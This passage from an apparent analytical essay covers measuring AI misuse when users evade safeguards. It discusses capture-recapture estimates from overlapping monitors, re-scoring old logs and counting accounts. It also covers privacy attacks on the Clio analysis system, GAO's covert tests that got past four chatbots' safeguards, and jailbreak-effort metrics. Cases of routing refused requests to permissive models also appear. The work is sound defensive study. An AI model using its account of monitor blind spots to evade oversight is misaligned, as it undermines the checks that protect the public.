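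Suppose there are 1,000 harmful requests, of which 600 are plainly worded and 400 are so indirect that neither monitor can catch them. The monitors could still produce the counts above, which give an estimate of 600. If users then reworded half of the plain requests so that neither monitor could catch them, A would flag 200, B would flag 150, and both would flag 100 of the same requests. The estimate would fall to 300, although there would still be 1,000 harmful requests.

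The estimate can also be too high. If A specialises in fraud and B in malware, they will share few flags, which inflates it. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a similar problem with two methods of extracting citations from mathematical text. One method found citations by label and the other by name, and only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name. Authors need only one of the two to cite a result, so the overlap was small and the estimate was inflated. False matches inflated it further. False alarms from monitors do the same if they lengthen the lists of flags without adding to the overlap.

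A random sample can replace the second monitor. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) explains that drawing the second list at random from the whole population makes the two lists independent by design. Suppose monitor A has 400 confirmed flags, and reviewers who read a random 5% of all traffic find 50 harmful requests, 20 of which A had flagged. A's estimated recall is then 40%, so the estimated total is 1,000 harmful requests.

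The company can make the estimate more precise by treating the 400 flags as known and scaling up only the 30 harmful requests that A missed. Each of these represents 20, so the total is again 400 + 600 = 1,000, with a 95% range of about 800 to 1,260. Reviewers still have to recognise the indirect requests, because any they overlook are not counted.

### Re-scoring old logs

When a company builds a better detector, it can run it on old traffic. Users wrote those requests before the detector existed, so they couldn't have been reacting to it. Suppose a company builds a new detector in June, uses it to re-score three earlier months, and has reviewers remove the false alarms:

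| Month of traffic | Harmful answers found at the time | Found by the June detector |
|---|---|---|
| January | 900 | 950 |
| March | 700 | 1,050 |
| May | 500 | 1,100 |

Harmful answers fell by 44% in the original counts but rose by 16% in the new ones, which also show that the old detector was missing more of them each month.

Even the new series may be too low, especially for recent months, because by June the company has had five months to discover the wordings people used in January but only one to discover those from May. As with chargebacks, it should compare months after equal delays, for example by re-scoring each month's traffic three months later. But the detector will change between June and September, so the company should also run the September version on the older months to see how much of any change in the estimates comes from the detector.

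Companies already relabel data when their measuring tools change. Pinterest does this periodically when its policies or prompts change. After OpenAI changed its graders, it recomputed GPT-5's scores on a set of test prompts so they could be compared with later models' scores.

A company can re-score old traffic only while it still has the logs. If it keeps traffic for 30 days, it can't use a detector built in June to measure harmful use in January. It could keep a small random sample for longer, with names and other identifying details removed. However, if 1 in 10,000 answers is harmful, a sample of 1,000 exchanges a day would contain only about three harmful answers a month, so a useful archive of rare harms would have to be much larger.

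### Counting accounts

In 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did.

A useful measure for tracking evasion is the share of accounts that received at least one harmful answer in a week. It counts a person once whether they got the answer on the first attempt or the fourth. In the earlier example of 100 people who learned to reword their requests, refusals rose and then fell to zero, but this measure would have risen from 0 to 40, 80 and then 100, and stayed there.

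To get this measure, a company should choose accounts at random and examine all of each account's conversations for the week. Counting the accounts that appear in a random sample of conversations doesn't work, because a 1% sample has a 1% chance of catching an account with one harmful conversation but an 18% chance of catching an account with 20. Dobi and colleagues suggest a version for social media that requires less review, in which the company samples users and then samples some of what each user saw, though they leave the details for later work. For chatbots, reviewing only some of a user's conversations could miss a harmful task that the user had divided into innocent-looking pieces.

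Examining whole accounts also lets the company link a refusal in one conversation to a successful retry in another. But the company would still count someone with three accounts three times, unless it linked the accounts in some other way, such as by nearly identical wording.

### Measuring without reading conversations

Most people whose conversations enter a random sample have done nothing wrong, so letting staff read the conversations is a serious intrusion. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presents Anthropic's system for studying millions of conversations without human reviewers reading them. A language model extracts the main features of each conversation, and the system groups similar conversations. Another model then summarises each group, and a final one checks the summaries for private details.

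*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio on 1.5 million Claude conversations to measure how often the chatbot risked distorting people's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem, which included Claude confirming delusions or making up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The study shows that a company can measure rates below 1 in 1,000 this way. But its initial screening classifier missed just over 10% of the relevant conversations, and the study deliberately excluded users with malicious intent, whom a study of evasion would have to include.

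Some privacy protections make rare harm or repeated attempts hard to measure:

- **Removing small groups:** Clio discards groups with few conversations, for example fewer than 50. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of a million contains about ten cases, and a group of ten would disappear. Classifying each conversation separately and publishing only the total avoids this.
- **Ignoring individuals:** Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* promises that this kind of analysis never examines a specific person's behaviour. Sharma and colleagues could therefore study only single conversations, which rules out counting by account.

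These protections are also less secure than they may appear. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats. By planting conversations of their own, they got the summaries to reveal a target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a 2026 pilot in which three outside institutions used the system in their own studies. A privacy audit found no way to identify users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not consider an attacker who plants conversations and reads the published summaries.

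*Differential privacy* mathematically guarantees that the published results are almost equally likely whether or not any one conversation was in the data. Companies usually achieve this by adding random noise. *Urania* (2025) applies it to summaries of chatbot conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) used Urania to study requests to Google's image generator, Nano Banana, without anyone viewing the conversations. The study also had the system answer multiple-choice questions about each conversation and add up the answers. A company could use the same method to ask whether each AI response broke its policy.

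The noise matters most for rare harms. At a typical setting, in 95% of cases it changes a count by at most about three, which is negligible for a count of 1,000 but not for a count of five. If the privacy guarantee has to cover a person with up to 20 conversations, the noise in a count of conversations must be 20 times as large. Counting accounts instead of conversations avoids this increase, because each account adds at most one to the total.

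### Traffic missing from the sample

Privacy choices can also remove traffic from the sample. Williams and colleagues included only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. Meta's prevalence figures also exclude private messages.

These gaps can make the estimate far too low if harmful use is concentrated in them. Suppose a sample covers 80% of traffic and the prevalence of harmful use in it is 0.02%. If prevalence in the other 20% is ten times as high, prevalence across all traffic is 0.056%, nearly three times the estimate. If people who want harmful answers learn to use temporary chats or delete their conversations, measured prevalence will fall as they leave the sample. A company should therefore publish the share of traffic its sample covers and watch whether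 that share changes after it tightens a safeguard.

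## Evidence from covert tests, incidents and investigations

Sampling traffic works only if whoever labels the sample recognises the harmful answers in it. Testers who send the requests themselves avoid this problem because they know what they were seeking and can see whether they got it. Investigators who follow up a suspicious account can find misuse that no single message reveals, and police sometimes learn after a crime that the offender had consulted a chatbot.

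### Covert tests of four platforms

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used AI platforms. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its staff chose two attack scenarios with experts' help and randomly assigned one to each platform. The testers triggered safeguards on all four platforms, which declined requests, removed information or suspended accounts. They got past the safeguards every time and obtained attack-planning information from each platform in under 12 hours. They then confirmed through research, surveillance and interviews with experts that the information was viable.

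A company's usual statistics would have made its safeguards look successful in these tests. Suppose a tester gets a complete plan after sending 50 requests, although the model refuses 30 of them and the company then suspends the account. The company logs the 30 refusals and the suspension as signs that its safeguards are working, but it logs nothing for the plan unless a monitor recognised it.

If a company can find the test accounts in its logs, it can see which harmful answers its monitors flagged and which they missed. It could also run similar tests itself, using staff whose accounts the monitoring team can't identify.

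The GAO results show that people could get past the safeguards, but not how often anyone does. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO tested each platform only once and did not disclose which platform produced which result. A single success is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. Four successes in four tests are stronger evidence, because there would be less than a 5% chance of that result if all four platforms had the same success rate, below 47%.

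The companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests. GAO also notes that the information was not new, although the platforms assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. The tests show that the platforms could save an attacker time.

### How much effort a bypass takes

Skilled testers can track whether safeguards are improving by attacking each new model and recording how long they need to get past its safeguards. Unlike a refusal count, this measure allows for learning, because a tester who fails with one wording tries another. It also estimates the effort needed for evasion, which the theory of strategic users assumes is known.

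The fortyfold increase AISI found in the time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse is a measure of this kind. AISI found such increases only for certain models and categories of request. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, AISI's testers had recently needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot. That test concerned hacking, so its result can't be compared directly with the times for biological misuse.

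*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, tested four models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

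The $14,000 is a lower limit, because the testers stopped without succeeding. Leaving out unsuccessful attempts can make a better safeguard look worse. Suppose five testers each spend up to 40 hours trying to break an old safeguard, and five equally skilled testers do the same with a new one.

| | Hours taken by those who succeeded | Gave up after 40 hours | Average time to success | Total hours per success |
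|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old safeguard | 2, 10, 20, 30, 38 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| New safeguard | 4 | 4 | 4 | 164 |

The average time to success falls from 20 hours to 4, even though four of the five testers now fail, because it counts only the tester who succeeded. Dividing all five testers' hours by the number of successes avoids this error, but one success is too few for a precise estimate.

Testers also get better at evading safeguards, which can hide improvements in the safeguards. Suppose they needed ten hours to get past last year's model when it was new, and need ten hours to get past this year's. If they can now get past last year's model in two hours, the new model takes them five times as long as the old one. To make this comparison, a company has to keep the old model and its safeguards in working order, as it does for a replay.

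The hours testers take don't directly show how long an ordinary user would need. GAO cautions that the time can vary with the topic and the user's experience. Experts are paid to keep trying and don't mind losing an account. A beginner might need much longer, or only a minute if they paste in a text that somebody else has found. AISI's experts also look for universal jailbreaks, while a user may want just one answer, which can be much easier to get.

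The effort required also doesn't measure how many people are willing to make it. Suppose 1,000 people want a harmful answer, 50 of them would spend an hour getting it, and a new safeguard raises the time needed from one hour to six. The new safeguard stops only five people if 45 of those 50 would persist for six hours, but it stops 45 if just five would.

### Why a fixed set of prompts ages

Sending every model the same list of prompts takes less work. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots with prepared prompts from fictional would-be attackers. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of the chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Claude was one of the two exceptions and the only chatbot that consistently discouraged violence, which it did in 76% of responses.

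Yet GAO's testers, who could adapt after a refusal, got past the safeguards on all four platforms they tested, including Claude. The two studies used different tasks and may have used different versions of the models, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. But a good result on prepared prompts doesn't rule out failure against someone who keeps trying.

A fixed list of test prompts also becomes less informative as developers respond to it. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 50 of 500 test prompts, and the developer trains it on those failures until only ten remain, cutting the failure rate from 10% to 2%. If the model has learned only to recognise those prompts, it will still fail on 10% of new ones. Even if the developer never trains on the list, users will move on to wordings it doesn't include. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) concluded that safeguards need continuous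 development, and the same is true of the tests.

An old list of test prompts is still useful for checking that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. When a company replaces the list, it should run both versions on the same model. If the model fails on 2% of the old prompts and 10% of the new ones, the increase comes from the change of list, not a decline in protection.

### What Anthropic's investigators found

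Companies also learn about misuse by investigating suspicious accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) presents case studies of operations that the company's Threat Intelligence team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The case studies cover seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation.

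Anthropic writes that the cases are the most notable and novel activity it has identified and "aren't typical misuse", so we can't use them to estimate how common any kind of misuse is. If four of ten published cases involved cyberattacks, for example, it wouldn't follow that 40% of misuse did. The cases are more useful as evidence of what the ordinary statistics miss.

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. It also blocked all the related exchanges, so the safeguard would have looked completely successful in a count of blocks. But Anthropic's staff investigated further because they were worried by the combination of the topic and a military research institute. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Its developers had set it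 up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The developers later changed the platform to send biology requests directly to more permissive models, and tested that these requests did not reach Claude. Refusals and flags on Claude would fall as a result, although the researchers were still asking for the same things.

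People can also move between one company's models. Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu experiments, using only some of Anthropic's weakest models because classifiers block such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave only limited help. The safeguards did reduce the harm in this case, but someone who looked only at the stronger models would have overestimated the reduction.

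Apart from one distillation case, none of the published cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This could mean that misuse of those models was rare or that investigators missed it. The bird flu case and a distillation campaign by the Chinese company Zhipu both support the first explanation. Zhipu's employees gave up on Fable and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. These cases don't rule out successful but undetected misuse of Fable.

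Investigators can detect some harms only by looking beyond single exchanges. One studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps it advertised as fully human. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play service, and Anthropic found that the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange. Reviewers of a random sample of exchanges would probably have judged most of them harmless.

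### Counts of bans and disrupted operations

The number of operations a company disrupts depends on how many there are and on how hard it looks:

**operations found = operations under way × share that investigators find**

Suppose 100 misuse operations are under way and investigators find 10% of them. The next year the company doubles its team, which now finds 20%, while the number of operations drops to 75. The number found rises from 10 to 15, so misuse seems to have grown by half when it has fallen by a quarter. If the company instead moved half its investigators to other work, the number found could fall while misuse grew.

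Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses. Without the search, most of these efforts might never have been counted. A company could get a more useful trend by repeating such a search every quarter with the same methods and staff hours. It would still have to account for operators who learn to avoid the search.

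One operation can also account for thousands of bans. Anthropic attributes the largest distillation campaign it has measured to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who had a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned these, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. The bans would have added almost 5,000 to the published total with little lasting effect on the campaign. Conversely, one account that Anthropic investigated for its biology cases was a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers.

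These campaigns explain little of the jump in Anthropic's bans to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's counts of fraudulent accounts for Alibaba's first pool and three other Chinese companies add up to about 12,000, roughly 0.1% of the 11.4 million, and some of that activity took place after June. But Anthropic also strengthened its classifiers for distillation in 2026, and it bans suspicious accounts that fail an identity check, so tougher enforcement may explain part of the jump.

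The mix of banned accounts depends on how a company searches for them. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They attribute the rise mainly to attackers using AI for more dangerous work, but say better detection may have contributed.

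Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which could also have affected the trend. For example, if the sample had 100 higher-risk accounts in each half, but investigators documented 200 low-risk ones in the first half and only 79 in the second, the higher-risk share would rise from 33% to 56%. They do have some evidence of a real change, because the accounts increasingly asked for help with tasks that attackers carry out after breaking into a network. But Anthropic has since expanded its detectors to look for the behaviour of the highest-risk accounts, so next year's bans may include more of them even if attackers don't change.

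### Incidents and real-world outcomes

Crimes and accidents are important evidence because they can come to light even when a user has reworded requests to avoid a monitor's flag. According to ABC News, authorities have said that gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings.

This evidence comes too late to guide day-to-day monitoring, however. An attack may follow months after the conversation, and police may take months more to find that conversation. By then the company may have replaced both the model and its safeguards. As with chargebacks, recent periods look better than they were. Even a planned test is slow to produce public evidence. GAO ran its tests in the spring, but Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, notes that the whole audit lasted until October, and the results came out in November.

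Serious incidents are also too rare to reveal most trends. Suppose one in 10,000 harmful answers contributes to an attack. If harmful answers double from 10,000 to 20,000 a year, the expected number of attacks rises from one to two, but there is still a 41% chance of at most one attack in the second year. A year without incidents is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards are working.

Incident counts don't depend on the company's detectors, but an incident is counted only if somebody looks for a link to AI. Suppose ten attackers a year consult a chatbot, and police examine the chat histories of two of them in one year and six in the next. The number of recorded cases would triple even though the attackers' behavior hadn't changed.

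It is often unclear how much an AI system contributed to an attack, or which system did. An offender who asked a chatbot for information that was easy to find elsewhere might have carried out the same attack without it. Operations can also combine several systems. The dating studio used Claude for its personas and other companies' models for images and suggested replies, so each company could see only part of the operation. A count of completed attacks would also omit failed attempts, such as those by users in Yemen who, according to ABC News, tried to use Claude to build missiles.

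Individual incidents can be more useful than their total number, because a company can trace each one through its logs, if it still has them. Suppose it finds the harmful conversations behind 20 incidents that came to light through the police, and its monitor had flagged eight of them. The monitor's estimated recall on such cases would be about 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 64%. The interval is wide, and the estimate covers only the kinds of harm that lead to a police investigation. But because the cases were not selected by the monitor, they can include harmful conversations it missed.
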